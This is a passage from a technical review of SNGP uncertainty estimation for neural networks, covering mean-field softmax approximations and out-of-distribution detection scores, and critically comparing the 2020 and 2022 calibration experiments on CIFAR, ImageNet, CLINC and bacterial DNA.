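The average of Φ(λa) is exact because Φ(λa) is itself a probability, that of an independent standard Gaussian Z being less than λa. If a has mean m and variance v, then Z − λ(a − m) is Gaussian with variance 1 + λ²v, and the average is the chance that it is less than λm. Replacing Φ by the sigmoid again at the end gives

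$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)] \;\approx\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda m}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2 v}}\right) \;\approx\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} v}}\right).$$

For a logit with a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, numerical integration gives 0.775, the version that stops at Φ gives 0.783, and the final formula gives 0.777. Mucsányi and colleagues also found that the last step improves the approximation, although computers can evaluate Φ without it, and they suggest that the sigmoid's heavier tails are the reason. Instead of π/8, some users prefer a factor of 3/π², which matches the variances of the two curves' underlying distributions rather than the curves' slopes.

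### Several classes

Jean Daunizeau published the main steps of an extension to several classes in 2017. Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, credit him with them, add two simpler variants and apply all three to uncertainty in neural networks. The derivation begins by rewriting the softmax as a set of two-way comparisons. Since e^(−d) = 1/σ(d) − 1,

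$$\text{softmax}_k(a) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \ne k} e^{-(a_k - a_i)}} = \left(2 - K + \sum_{i \ne k} \frac{1}{\sigma(a_k - a_i)}\right)^{-1}.$$

So far this is exact. The "mean-field" step replaces each sigmoid by its average, as if the average of a nonlinear function were the function of the averages. The probit approximation then supplies those averages:

$$p_k \approx \left(1 + \sum_{i \ne k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{m_k - m_i}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, v_{ki}}}\right)\right)^{-1}.$$

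The variants differ only in v_ki, the variance they assign to the gap between logits k and i.

| Variant | Variance of the gap, v_ki | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| mf0 | v_k | Uncertainty about the competing logit |
| mf1 | v_k + v_i | Covariance between the two logits |
| mf2 | v_k + v_i − 2V_ki | Neither, but it needs all K² entries of V |

The formula scales the gaps differently for different classes, so the K results may not sum to one. Lu and colleagues therefore divide each by their total. With two classes, mf2 is the probit approximation applied to the gap.

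With more classes, the mean-field step can be very inaccurate. Suppose one logit's variance grows without limit while the other logits are known exactly. That logit is far above all the others half the time and far below them the other half, so its true average probability approaches ½. All three variants instead approach 1/K (0.001 for ImageNet) before the division by the total, because they treat the K − 1 comparisons separately even though all of them depend on the same uncertain logit. If every logit's variance grows at the same rate, the true average does approach 1/K.

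Lu and colleagues had no exact value for the integral, so they checked their variants indirectly. They put a Gaussian over the last layer of a small network trained on MNIST digits and tested how well it could tell the digits from NotMNIST, a dataset of letters in many typefaces. The AUROC was 0.935 with 20 samples, 0.962 with 500 and 0.969 with any of the variants. These results show that the formulas are useful, but not that they are accurate, because sampling converges on the true average. The variant that ignores the most, mf0, had the lowest ECE, at 0.002 compared with 0.005 for the other two and for 500 samples, so errors in the approximation may have improved the scores.

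Extending the Gaussian from the last layer to all three layers of that network left the AUROC of mf0 unchanged, at 0.969. This gives some support for treating the hidden layers as certain, as SNGP does, but the evidence comes only from a very small network.

### The formula SNGP uses

SNGP uses mf0. It has one variance v for all classes, so every gap gets the same divisor and the formula reduces to an ordinary softmax:

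$$p(x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\text{logits}(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, v(x)}}\right).$$

The probabilities now sum to one without correction. For mean logits of (4, 1, 0), the top probability changes with the variance as follows. The last column treats the three logits as independent.

| Variance v | Divisor | SNGP's formula | mf1 | Numerical integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
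| 1 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 2.98 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

SNGP's formula still gives overconfident probabilities because it leaves out the variance of the competing logits. In the earlier hundred-point example with two softmax logits, this omission nearly cancels the error from treating the logits as independent at the training points. The full calculation gave the gap between the logits a variance of 0.105 there, and treating them as independent raised it to 0.20. SNGP's formula uses the variance of one logit, 0.10. Far from the data the errors no longer cancel, because the gap has a variance of 2 and the formula uses 1.

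The formula divides every logit by the same positive number, which preserves their order, so it can change the confidence in the predicted class but not the class itself. Any difference in accuracy between SNGP and an ordinary network must therefore come from training with the GP layer and spectral normalization.

### The kernel amplitude as a temperature

Temperature scaling is an older remedy for overconfidence. It divides all logits by a single number T, chosen after training on held-out data. SNGP's divisor plays the same role but varies from input to input. Writing u(x) for the variance at a kernel amplitude of 1, it is

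$$T(x) = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\sigma^2\, u(x)}.$$

The amplitude σ² sets how strongly the variance affects confidence. With σ² = 1 and a prior variance of 1, the divisor cannot exceed 1.18, so the logits (4, 1, 0) keep a top probability of at least 0.90 however unfamiliar the input is. With σ² = 20, the same logits give 0.87 for a familiar input with u = 0.1 and 0.62 for an unfamiliar one with u = 1. The factor π/8 only multiplies σ², so tuning σ² makes the choice between π/8 and 3/π² irrelevant.

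Liu and colleagues choose the amplitude that minimizes negative log-likelihood on a small held-out set of in-domain examples. They avoid the training set because a large network overfits it, making variance estimates from it unreliable. But the held-out examples are mostly familiar, so the amplitude is chosen for how much it should reduce confidence on familiar inputs, even though it also determines the reduction on all other inputs.

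How well this carries over depends on how much the variances differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs need a divisor of 1.5. If they have u = 0.1, the tuned amplitude is about 32, and an unfamiliar input with u = 1 gets a divisor of 3.7. In the hundred-point example, however, a model that fitted its labels too closely had u = 0.91 even at the training points. The amplitude is then 3.5 and an unfamiliar input gets a divisor of 1.54, so SNGP's adjustment hardly differs from ordinary temperature scaling.

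Liu and colleagues report that the amplitude generally has little effect on OOD detection, probably because multiplying every uncertainty by a constant preserves the ranking. The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if the variance itself is the score. For example, suppose one two-class input has a logit gap of 4 and an unscaled variance u = 1, and another has a gap of 2 and u = 0.1. With an amplitude of σ² = 1, the adjusted gaps are 3.4 and 2.0, so the model is more confident about the first input. With σ² = 100, they are 0.63 and 0.90, so it is more confident about the second.

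Lu and colleagues tuned two numbers, one that scales the covariance, as the amplitude does, and one that divides the logits, as an ordinary temperature does. On MNIST, the best NLL came from multiplying the covariance by 100 or more and using a logit temperature of at least 1. The best AUROC required a lower logit temperature, so good calibration and good detection can require different settings.

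### Would ordinary temperature scaling do as well?

SNGP's calibration benefits from a parameter tuned on held-out data, and the ordinary softmax network in the 2022 comparison has no such parameter. None of the nine methods in Liu and colleagues' main experiments is a softmax network with temperature scaling, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from input-dependent variances and how much comes from tuning one parameter.

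The closest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who did compare temperature scaling with mf0, but on ordinary networks with a Gaussian over the last layer and no spectral normalization or random Fourier features. Their OOD dataset, LSUN, contains photographs of scenes.

| Method | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet NLL | AUROC, CIFAR-100 against LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
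| Ordinary softmax | 0.104 | 1.03 | 0.030 | 0.92 | 0.800 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.92 | 0.021 | 0.92 | 0.843 |
| mf0 | 0.015 | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0.91 | 0.899 |

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling achieved about four-fifths of mf0's improvement in ECE and nearly all of its improvement in NLL. On ImageNet, it achieved a little under half of the improvement in ECE. It also achieved less than half of the improvement in OOD detection, where input-dependent variance ought to matter most.

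The comparison favours mf0 somewhat, since it had two tuned numbers instead of one. For the detection task, Lu and colleagues also tuned both numbers on held-out AUROC, which requires examples of OOD inputs, while SNGP's amplitude does not need any. Even so, the results suggest that a temperature-scaled softmax would match much of SNGP's calibration on familiar images. It would be less likely to do so under distribution shift, because a temperature chosen on clean images stays the same when the images become blurred or noisy.

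### Uncertainty scores from the same outputs

OOD detection requires one score per input, and several such scores can be computed from a single SNGP model. The simplest is one minus the maximum class probability. Entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, also accounts for how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Both use only the final probabilities, so they are high for unfamiliar inputs and for familiar but ambiguous ones.

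The variance depends on where the input's features lie relative to the training data, not on the probabilities predicted for that input. This makes it the most direct measure of distance in SNGP, but overfitting can remove most of the difference in variance between inputs near the training data and inputs far from it, as in the hundred-point example.

The Dempster–Shafer score uses the size of the logits. Its name comes from a theory of evidence in which a model can assign some of its belief to "don't know". The score treats e^(logit) as the amount of evidence for a class:

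$$u_{\text{DS}}(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\text{logit}_k(x)}}.$$

Three sets of logits show how it differs from the scores based on probabilities.

| Logits | Likely situation | 1 − maximum probability | Entropy | Dempster–Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | Familiar and clear | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| (4, 4, 0) | Familiar but ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| (0, 0, 0) | Far from all training data | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

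The ambiguous input gets the lowest Dempster–Shafer score because there is strong evidence for two classes. The score is therefore useful for finding unfamiliar inputs but not ambiguous ones.

The score suits a GP output layer with an RBF kernel because the layer's logits return to zero far from the data. But in the two-feature dense-layer example, the score is 0.39 at the training examples of B and 0.0001 at the distant point (10, 0), so it would rank the unfamiliar input as far more certain. For SNGP, Liu and colleagues found that switching from maximum probability to the Dempster–Shafer score raised the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN from 0.960 to 0.984.

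Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities and the loss unchanged but makes the Dempster–Shafer score much smaller. Training usually limits such shifts, because the gradients of the log loss with respect to the K logits sum to zero. If gradient descent starts with output weights of zero, the logits of any input continue to sum to zero. The score then cannot exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only when all the logits are zero.

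Mutual information, the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual samples, also separates ambiguity from lack of knowledge. If every sample gives two classes 50% each, the mutual information is zero. If half the samples give 100% to one class and half give 100% to the other, it is log 2, or 0.69, although the averaged probabilities are the same. SNGP's closed formula returns only the average, so computing mutual information requires sampling or a different approximation.

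### Replacing the softmax

Mucsányi and colleagues argue that the softmax causes the difficulty and that a classifier should use an output function whose average over uncertain logits is easier to compute. They object that sampling takes time and adds noise, and that the mean-field formula is not guaranteed to be accurate.

The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. For a Gaussian logit with mean m and variance v, the average of the exponential is exactly e^(m + v/2). Normalizing these averages in SNGP gives the ordinary softmax of the means, with no effect from the uncertainty, because every class has the same variance and the factor e^(v/2) cancels.

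The 2025 method replaces the exponential with Φ (which the paper calls normCDF) or with a sigmoid. For Φ, the averaged probabilities become

$$p_k \approx \frac{\Phi\!\left(m_k/\sqrt{1 + v_k}\right)}{\sum_j \Phi\!\left(m_j/\sqrt{1 + v_j}\right)}.$$

With mean logits of (2, −2, −2), the top probability is 0.96 at variance 0, 0.85 at variance 1 and 0.50 at variance 20. When all the means are zero, the prediction is uniform.

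The average of each Φ is exact, but dividing by the total is still an approximation, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages unless the denominator is constant. The sigmoid version also relies on the probit approximation. Mucsányi and colleagues prove a two-term bound on the error for the sigmoid, but not for Φ. One term comes from the probit approximation and does not grow with the number of classes, and the other shrinks as the variance of the total decreases.

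On ImageNet, the mean KL divergence between each formula's probabilities and the average of 10,000 samples from the same model was 0.006 for both Φ and the sigmoid and 0.033 for the mean-field softmax. The mean-field formula is therefore a less accurate approximation, but this may matter little in practice. On CIFAR-10, with a Laplace approximation over the last layer, it gave an ECE of 0.012, compared with 0.010 for 1,000 samples, a difference within the variation between runs.

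Each Φ or sigmoid output lies between 0 and 1, so training can instead treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and minimize the sum of the binary log losses. Mucsányi and colleagues fit a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors, to the mean and variance of the outputs so that they can compute mutual information without sampling.

They tested the outputs with three sources of logit variances: a last-layer Laplace approximation, a network that learns the variances directly, and their own implementation of SNGP. Like TensorFlow's default, this implementation gives every training example a weight of 1 in the precision matrix instead of p(1 − p). The table gives the results for the GP models, averaged over five runs.

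| Dataset and network | Output function | NLL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet 28-5 | Softmax | 0.972 | 77.8% |
| | Φ | 0.900 | 79.0% |
| | Sigmoid | 1.000 | 78.4% |
| ImageNet, small vision transformer | Softmax | 0.867 | 78.9% |
| | Φ | 0.770 | 80.7% |
| | Sigmoid | 0.812 | 80.0% |

Φ was best on both datasets, while the sigmoid had a worse NLL than the softmax on CIFAR-100. SNGP with a sigmoid was the best combination for detecting corrupted CIFAR-10 images, although the softmax models generally did about as well as the others.

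The accuracy gain of 1.8 percentage points on ImageNet must come from training rather than better averaging, because with a shared variance the formula for Φ preserves the order of the logits, just as SNGP's does. Some of the improvement in NLL probably comes from training too. Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge that the binary loss helps even without logit variances, but their own check gave mixed results. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the sigmoid lowered NLL from 0.937 to 0.915, while Φ lowered it only to 0.935. They did not report results for a GP model trained with the binary loss but evaluated without its variance, which would have shown how much the new averages contribute.

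## The developers' experiments of 2020 and 2022

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP for a 2020 conference paper and again for a 2022 journal paper. Both times, they also tested DNN-GP, which has only the GP layer, and DNN-SN, which has only the spectral normalization. In 2020, an image classifier seemed to need both components, but in 2022, on the same images and with the same kind of network, the GP layer alone gave nearly all the improvement.

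Reviewers raised a related point before the first paper was published. When Liu and colleagues submitted it to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, three of the four reviewers recommended acceptance and one clearly recommended rejection. The meta-reviewer shared the concerns behind the rejection but thought the debate might make the paper worth publishing. The meta-reviewer also described the GP part and the spectral normalization part as "two clearly distinct algorithms".

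### Two ovals and two moons

Both papers begin with two-dimensional datasets, which are easy to plot. Each has 500 training points from each of two classes, plus a separate cluster of OOD points left out of training. In "two ovals", the classes are nearly flat Gaussian clouds that a straight line can separate. In "two moons", they are crescents that need a curved boundary. The network has twelve residual layers of 128 units.

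A GP that worked directly on the two coordinates was the standard for comparison. It was confident near the training points and uncertain everywhere else, including at the OOD cluster. An ensemble of ten networks and a network with Monte Carlo dropout were uncertain only near the decision boundary, so they were confident about the OOD cluster. DNN-GP's uncertainty still depended strongly on the boundary, but SNGP's looked much like the GP's.

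The 2020 plots show uncertainty as the variance of the logit for the GP models, but as the closeness of the predicted probability p to ½ for the ensemble and dropout. This favours the GP models, because an input's variance does not depend directly on its distance from the decision boundary. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues plot every model with the probability measure, 1 − 2|p − ½|, and acknowledge that the boundary then has a stronger influence. They suggest that the variance may be the better measure of uncertainty. In 2022 they used 4p(1 − p) for all the models, and SNGP still resembled the GP. This measure generally gives higher values than the earlier probability measure. For example, a probability of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.36 instead of 0.20.

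In the 2022 one-dimensional regression test, a GP with inducing points did not return to its prior away from the data, while the random-feature GP did. Liu and colleagues do not claim that this shows random features are better in general, and they say a more modern inducing-point method may fix the problem.

### The 2020 results

The main experiments used a Wide ResNet 28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They measured calibration under distribution shift on copies of the test images corrupted in 15 ways at five levels of severity. For OOD detection, the unfamiliar images came from SVHN or the other CIFAR dataset, which is much harder to tell apart from the training data. A text experiment used BERT and CLINC, a dataset of requests to a chatbot. CLINC has 150 training sentences for each of the 150 kinds of request that the chatbot can handle, and 1,500 out-of-scope sentences that it should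 decline. The results are averages over ten training runs.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, every method had an accuracy between 94.7% and 96.6%, but the methods differed more on corrupted images. The plain network's ECE on corrupted images was 0.153. Spectral normalization alone raised it to 0.178 and the GP layer alone (DNN-GP) raised it to 0.175, but the two together (SNGP) lowered it to 0.090, close to the ten-network ensemble's 0.087. SNGP also classified corrupted images more accurately (74.6%) than the plain network (72.9%) or DNN-GP (71.7%), though less accurately than the ensemble (77.9%).

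The results on CIFAR-100 were less dramatic. The GP layer alone cut the ECE on corrupted images from 0.239 to 0.166, and adding spectral normalization cut it to 0.117, so the GP layer accounted for about 60% of the improvement. The ensemble had an ECE of 0.138.

SNGP had the highest AUPR on all four CIFAR detection tasks. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN it reached 0.990, compared with 0.976 for DNN-GP, 0.974 for DNN-SN, 0.964 for the ensemble and 0.781 for the plain network. The plain network's score looks anomalous. It is barely above the 0.72 expected from random guessing if SVHN is the positive class, yet DNN-SN and Monte Carlo dropout, which also have dense output layers, both scored above 0.97. The 0.21 gap between SNGP and the plain network is therefore a poor measure of what the method adds.

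SNGP's main practical advantage was speed. On CIFAR-10 it was about six times as fast as the ensemble and four times as fast as ten passes of Monte Carlo dropout. The timings are rough, however. The plain network took 3.91 ms per image on CIFAR-10 and 5.20 ms on CIFAR-100, although the two versions differ only in their number of outputs. SNGP took 60% longer than the plain network on CIFAR-10 but only 33% longer on CIFAR-100.

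### The 2022 rerun

For the journal paper, Liu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR experiments and also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a small convolutional network on bacterial DNA sequences. The DNA network learned ten classes of bacteria and had to detect sequences from 60 others, which scientists had discovered later. In practice, between 60% and 80% of the sequences in a sample can come from unknown classes.

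The table compares the two rounds. Lower is better for ECE, and higher is better for AUROC.

| Test | Plain network | DNN-SN | DNN-GP | SNGP | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ECE, 2020 | 0.153 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ECE, 2022 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100, ECE, 2020 | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.166 | 0.117 | 0.138 |
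| Corrupted CIFAR-100, ECE, 2022 | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN, AUROC, 2022 | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| Chatbot requests (CLINC), AUROC, both papers | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| Bacterial DNA, AUROC, 2022 | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.671 |

Between the two rounds, DNN-GP's ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.175 to 0.100, while SNGP's hardly changed. In 2022, DNN-GP also beat the plain network at detecting SVHN by as much as SNGP did, and DNN-GP and SNGP had the same ECE (0.017) and NLL (0.149) on clean CIFAR-10 images. Chance does not explain the change, because the 2020 gap in ECE between DNN-GP and SNGP on corrupted images was 0.085 and the variation between runs was about 0.01.

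Spectral normalization may still have helped a little in one CIFAR task, telling CIFAR-100 from SVHN, where SNGP's AUROC was 0.846 and DNN-GP's was 0.835. This gap means little alone because results varied by about 0.02 between runs, but SNGP kept a lead of 0.010 to 0.015 when Liu and colleagues combined each model with dropout, ensembles or data augmentation.

### What changed between the rounds

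Several settings changed at once, and neither paper tests them one at a time.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over uncertain logits | 10 samples | Mean-field formula |
| Kernel amplitude | Not adjustable | Tuned: 20 on CIFAR-10, 7.5 on CIFAR-100 |
| Precision matrix for CIFAR | Moving average | Exact sum |
| OOD score | Dempster–Shafer | Maximum probability |
| Detection metric | AUPR | AUROC |
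| Plain network's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 | 72.9% | 79.0% |

The OOD score and the detection metric have no effect on ECE, so they cannot explain the main discrepancy. The new score does not explain the detection results either. An appendix to the 2022 paper repeats the tests with the Dempster–Shafer score, and DNN-GP and SNGP remain level on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, at 0.984 and 0.982. (The main text quotes the 0.984, which the appendix lists under DNN-GP.)

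The amplitude is a better candidate because it directly affects calibration. The moving average used in 2020 distorted the overall level of the variances, and no adjustable amplitude was available to correct it. SNGP's variances may have happened to be a suitable size while DNN-GP's were not. If so, tuning the amplitude in 2022 would have corrected DNN-GP.

Results for DUQ-GP hint at the same conclusion. This model combines the GP layer with a gradient penalty instead of spectral normalization. In the 2022 experiments, its ECE on corrupted images was 0.149 for CIFAR-10 and 0.269 for CIFAR-100, almost the same as the plain network's. A GP layer is therefore not enough by itself for good calibration. The gradient penalty may have made calibration worse, or perhaps nobody tuned the model's amplitude, since the paper lists amplitudes only for SNGP.

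Sampling could also matter, because noise in an average over ten samples can change the predicted class. Liu and colleagues saw little difference between sampling and the mean-field formula, but did not report results for DNN-GP with ten samples.

None of this explains the last row of the table, where the plain network's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose by six percentage points. That network has no GP layer, amplitude or sampling, so something in the training or the evaluation must have changed. The two papers list identical learning rates and numbers of epochs for CIFAR. Both rounds used a shared code library, Uncertainty Baselines, and Google Research's *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* mentions that the library's developers tuned the settings of each method extensively over many iterations.

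A change in training could have made spectral normalization redundant. If the new settings kept the weights smaller, for example through a stronger penalty on large weights, few layers would have exceeded the bound of 6, and normalization would have had little effect. The 2022 results are consistent with this explanation, because DNN-SN and the plain network scored nearly the same on every CIFAR-10 measure. In 2020, their NLLs on corrupted images were 1.306 and 1.059 respectively, so normalization was clearly changing the network then. Neither paper reports the spectral norms of the trained layers, which would show whether the explanation is right.

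Two small experiments would narrow down the cause. One is to evaluate the 2022 models with the 2020 output settings, which requires no new training. The other is to tune the amplitude in the 2020 version of DNN-GP. Without these experiments, the 2022 results are the better guide to how the method behaves on CIFAR, because their baseline is stronger and the comparison does not depend on an uncontrolled variance level.

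### Chatbot requests and bacterial DNA

Spectral normalization has stronger support outside CIFAR, but there are problems with that evidence too.

On the chatbot requests, DNN-GP's AUROC was 0.941 and SNGP's was 0.969, slightly above the ensemble's 0.964. Calibration followed the 2020 pattern for corrupted CIFAR-10. The ECE was 0.024 for the plain network, 0.037 for DNN-SN, 0.075 for DNN-GP and 0.014 for SNGP. Adding spectral normalization to DNN-GP therefore had a large effect for a change to one layer, BERT's pooler.

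These CLINC results date from 2020. Every CLINC figure that appears in both papers is identical to the last digit, although the 2022 paper describes a different way of computing probabilities. Liu and colleagues therefore appear to have reused the old results and added only an ensemble of SNGP models. The best evidence that spectral normalization and the Gaussian process output layer are both necessary comes from the 2020 experiments. Because the CIFAR-10 finding from those experiments was not reproduced in a rerun, a rerun on CLINC would be especially useful.

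The CLINC calibration scores are also hard to interpret. Both papers compute them on familiar and out-of-scope sentences together, without explaining what counts as a correct answer for a sentence that has none. The plain network's NLL was 3.559, which cannot plausibly come from the familiar sentences alone. The network classified 96.5% of those correctly and with good calibration, so the average mistake would need a penalty of about 100 to produce that score.

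The DNA results come only from the 2022 round. Here normalization was at least as useful as the GP layer.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.4% | 0.049 | 0.487 | 0.640 |
| DNN-SN | 85.6% | 0.025 | 0.422 | 0.658 |
| DNN-GP | 85.2% | 0.041 | 0.457 | 0.654 |
| SNGP | 85.7% | 0.019 | 0.417 | 0.672 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 87.2% | 0.014 | 0.373 | 0.671 |

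DNN-SN achieved most of SNGP's improvement in every column except AUROC, where it achieved a little over half. This network has no skip connections, so normalization cannot have helped by guaranteeing that the network preserves distances. Normalization also improved accuracy on familiar sequences, which suggests that it acted as an ordinary regularizer and reduced overfitting.

The GP's variance can hardly have contributed. The tuned amplitude for this task was 0.001, and with a prior variance of 1 the mean-field formula changes the logits by at most 0.02%. Any benefit of the GP layer must have come from its mean logits, which depend on the cosines and on how the network trained with them. SNGP's detection was also weak in absolute terms, since it ranked about a third of the pairs of known and unknown sequences in the wrong order.

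### ImageNet

Liu and colleagues used ImageNet to test whether the method works with 1,000 classes. They left two competing single-network methods out of this experiment because those methods constrained the network too much and reduced its accuracy. They measured calibration and accuracy, but not OOD detection.

| Model | Accuracy, clean / corrupted | ECE, clean / corrupted | NLL, clean / corrupted |
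|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.2% / 40.5% | 0.032 / 0.103 | 0.939 / 3.21 |
| DNN-SN | 76.4% / 40.6% | 0.079 / 0.074 | 0.96 / 3.14 |
| DNN-GP | 76.0% / 41.3% | 0.017 / 0.049 | 0.93 / 3.06 |
| SNGP | 76.1% / 41.1% | 0.013 / 0.045 | 0.93 / 3.03 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.6% / 42.4% | 0.026 / 0.046 | 0.919 / 2.96 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9% / 44.9% | 0.017 / 0.047 | 0.857 / 2.82 |
| Ensemble of SNGP models | 78.1% / 44.9% | 0.039 / 0.050 | 0.851 / 2.77 |

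SNGP had a lower ECE than every other method, including the ensemble, in both conditions. Most of the gain again came from the GP layer. The further drop on corrupted images, from 0.049 to 0.045, was smaller than the variation between SNGP's training runs (0.012).

SNGP's advantage is much smaller when measured by NLL, which also rewards accuracy. On clean images, its NLL was only 1% better than the plain network's, and the deep ensemble's was far better. SNGP made the probabilities better calibrated without making the predictions more accurate, whereas the ensemble did improve accuracy. Someone with enough compute for several networks would still choose the ensemble.

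Spectral normalization alone raised the ECE on clean images from 0.032 to 0.079 but lowered it on corrupted ones. It probably reduced the network's confidence, which would make it underconfident on clean images but partly correct the plain network's overconfidence on corrupted ones.

### Other scores for unfamiliar images

Neither paper reports how well the variance of SNGP's logits detects OOD inputs on real datasets. In 2020, Liu and colleagues left the comparison of uncertainty measures to future work. The 2022 paper's appendix compares four scores, none of which is the variance.

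Two of them use the hidden features directly. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, scaled by how much the training features vary in each direction. The relative version subtracts from this the same kind of distance to the average of the whole training set, which removes differences unrelated to any class. The table gives AUROCs for an easy task and a hard one.

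| Score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN: plain | SNGP | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10: plain | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.795 | 0.798 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 0.954 | 0.982 | 0.804 | 0.784 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.959 | 0.915 | 0.780 | 0.576 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.924 | 0.931 | 0.809 | 0.804 |

On the easy task, SNGP with the Dempster–Shafer score was clearly best. On the hard task, SNGP had no advantage, and a plain network with the relative Mahalanobis distance scored highest. With the Dempster–Shafer score, SNGP was behind the plain network on the hard task, 0.784 to 0.804. In 2020, SNGP had led on the same task with the same score, 0.801 to 0.745 in AUPR. The two metrics need not agree, but a reversal this large is another sign that the networks differed between rounds.

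The ordinary Mahalanobis distance did very badly on SNGP's features, with an AUROC of 0.576 on the hard task. DNN-GP had the same problem (0.559), so the GP layer was responsible, not spectral normalization. Liu and colleagues suggest that GP models retain background features, which add irrelevant differences to the distance. The relative Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC to 0.804, which supports this explanation. The result also shows a drawback of keeping more information about the input, since some of it is irrelevant to whether the input is familiar.

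The appendix also uses textures and random noise as unfamiliar inputs for CIFAR-10. When scored by maximum probability, SNGP detected textures better (0.959) than DNN-GP (0.946) or the plain network (0.902). But the plain network reached 0.994 with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, above SNGP's best figure of 0.988. Every model detected random noise easily.

The results for IsoMax+, another single-network method, show that a network can be good at detection and still be badly calibrated. IsoMax+ classifies an image by the distance from its features to a learned prototype of each class. It had the best AUROC of any single network for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, at 0.918. However, its ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images was by far the worst, at 0.525, because it was extremely underconfident.

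### Ensembles, dropout and AugMix

Ensembles and dropout vary the hidden layers, which SNGP treats as certain, so Liu and colleagues expected them to complement SNGP. They also tried AugMix, which augments data with random mixtures of hand-designed operations. The table gives the ECE of the plain network and SNGP under each treatment.

| Treatment | CIFAR-10 corrupted: plain | SNGP | CIFAR-100 clean: plain | SNGP | CIFAR-100 corrupted: plain | SNGP |
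|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.099 | 0.107 | 0.030 | 0.258 | 0.060 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.099 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.092 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| AugMix | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.131 | 0.064 |

SNGP worked best in combination with ensembling. An ensemble of SNGP models was as accurate as an ordinary ensemble on clean images, and on corrupted images it was slightly more accurate and much better calibrated. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC against SVHN was also higher, at 0.967 compared with 0.947. The GP layer was again enough without spectral normalization, since an ensemble of DNN-GP models had an ECE of 0.041 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and an AUROC of 0.970. However, prediction with an ensemble again takes ten forward passes, which SNGP was meant to avoid.

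Ensembling SNGP models can also worsen calibration. On clean ImageNet images, the ensemble had an ECE of 0.039, three times that of a single SNGP model, and on bacterial DNA the ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.049. Averaging lowers confidence, so an ensemble of well-calibrated models is likely to be underconfident. Liu and colleagues chose separate amplitudes for the CIFAR ensembles (30 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for CIFAR-100), which can offset this effect, but they list none for the ImageNet ensemble.

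The worst case came from adding dropout, which raised SNGP's ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images from 0.030 to 0.128, above the 0.107 of a plain network. DNN-GP with dropout had an ECE of 0.126. On corrupted images, dropout nearly doubled SNGP's ECE. The paper's text nevertheless reports that both dropout and ensembles improved "all metrics" compared with a single model. Underconfidence is again the likely cause, because the variance and the dropout samples each reduce confidence, and the paper lists no separate amplitude for the combination. On CIFAR-10, however, dropout improved SNGP's calibration, so users would have to check the combination on their own data.

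AugMix was the most effective single change on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It raised the plain network's accuracy from 79.0% to 87.5% and lowered its ECE to 0.035, below SNGP's 0.099. Part of this advantage is specific to the test because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the corrupted images are close to the altered images that AugMix uses in training. Good augmentations are also hard to find for DNA sequences. On CIFAR-100, AugMix raised SNGP's accuracy on corrupted images from 55.3% to 66.4% but slightly worsened its calibration.

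The paper also argues that augmentation and spectral normalization have overlapping effects, citing as evidence that AugMix narrowed the gap between DNN-GP and SNGP. The published figures do not support this. On CIFAR-10 there was almost no gap without AugMix, and in detecting SVHN with a CIFAR-100 model, SNGP's lead grew from 0.011 without AugMix to 0.015 with it.

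## 2021: inducing points instead of random features

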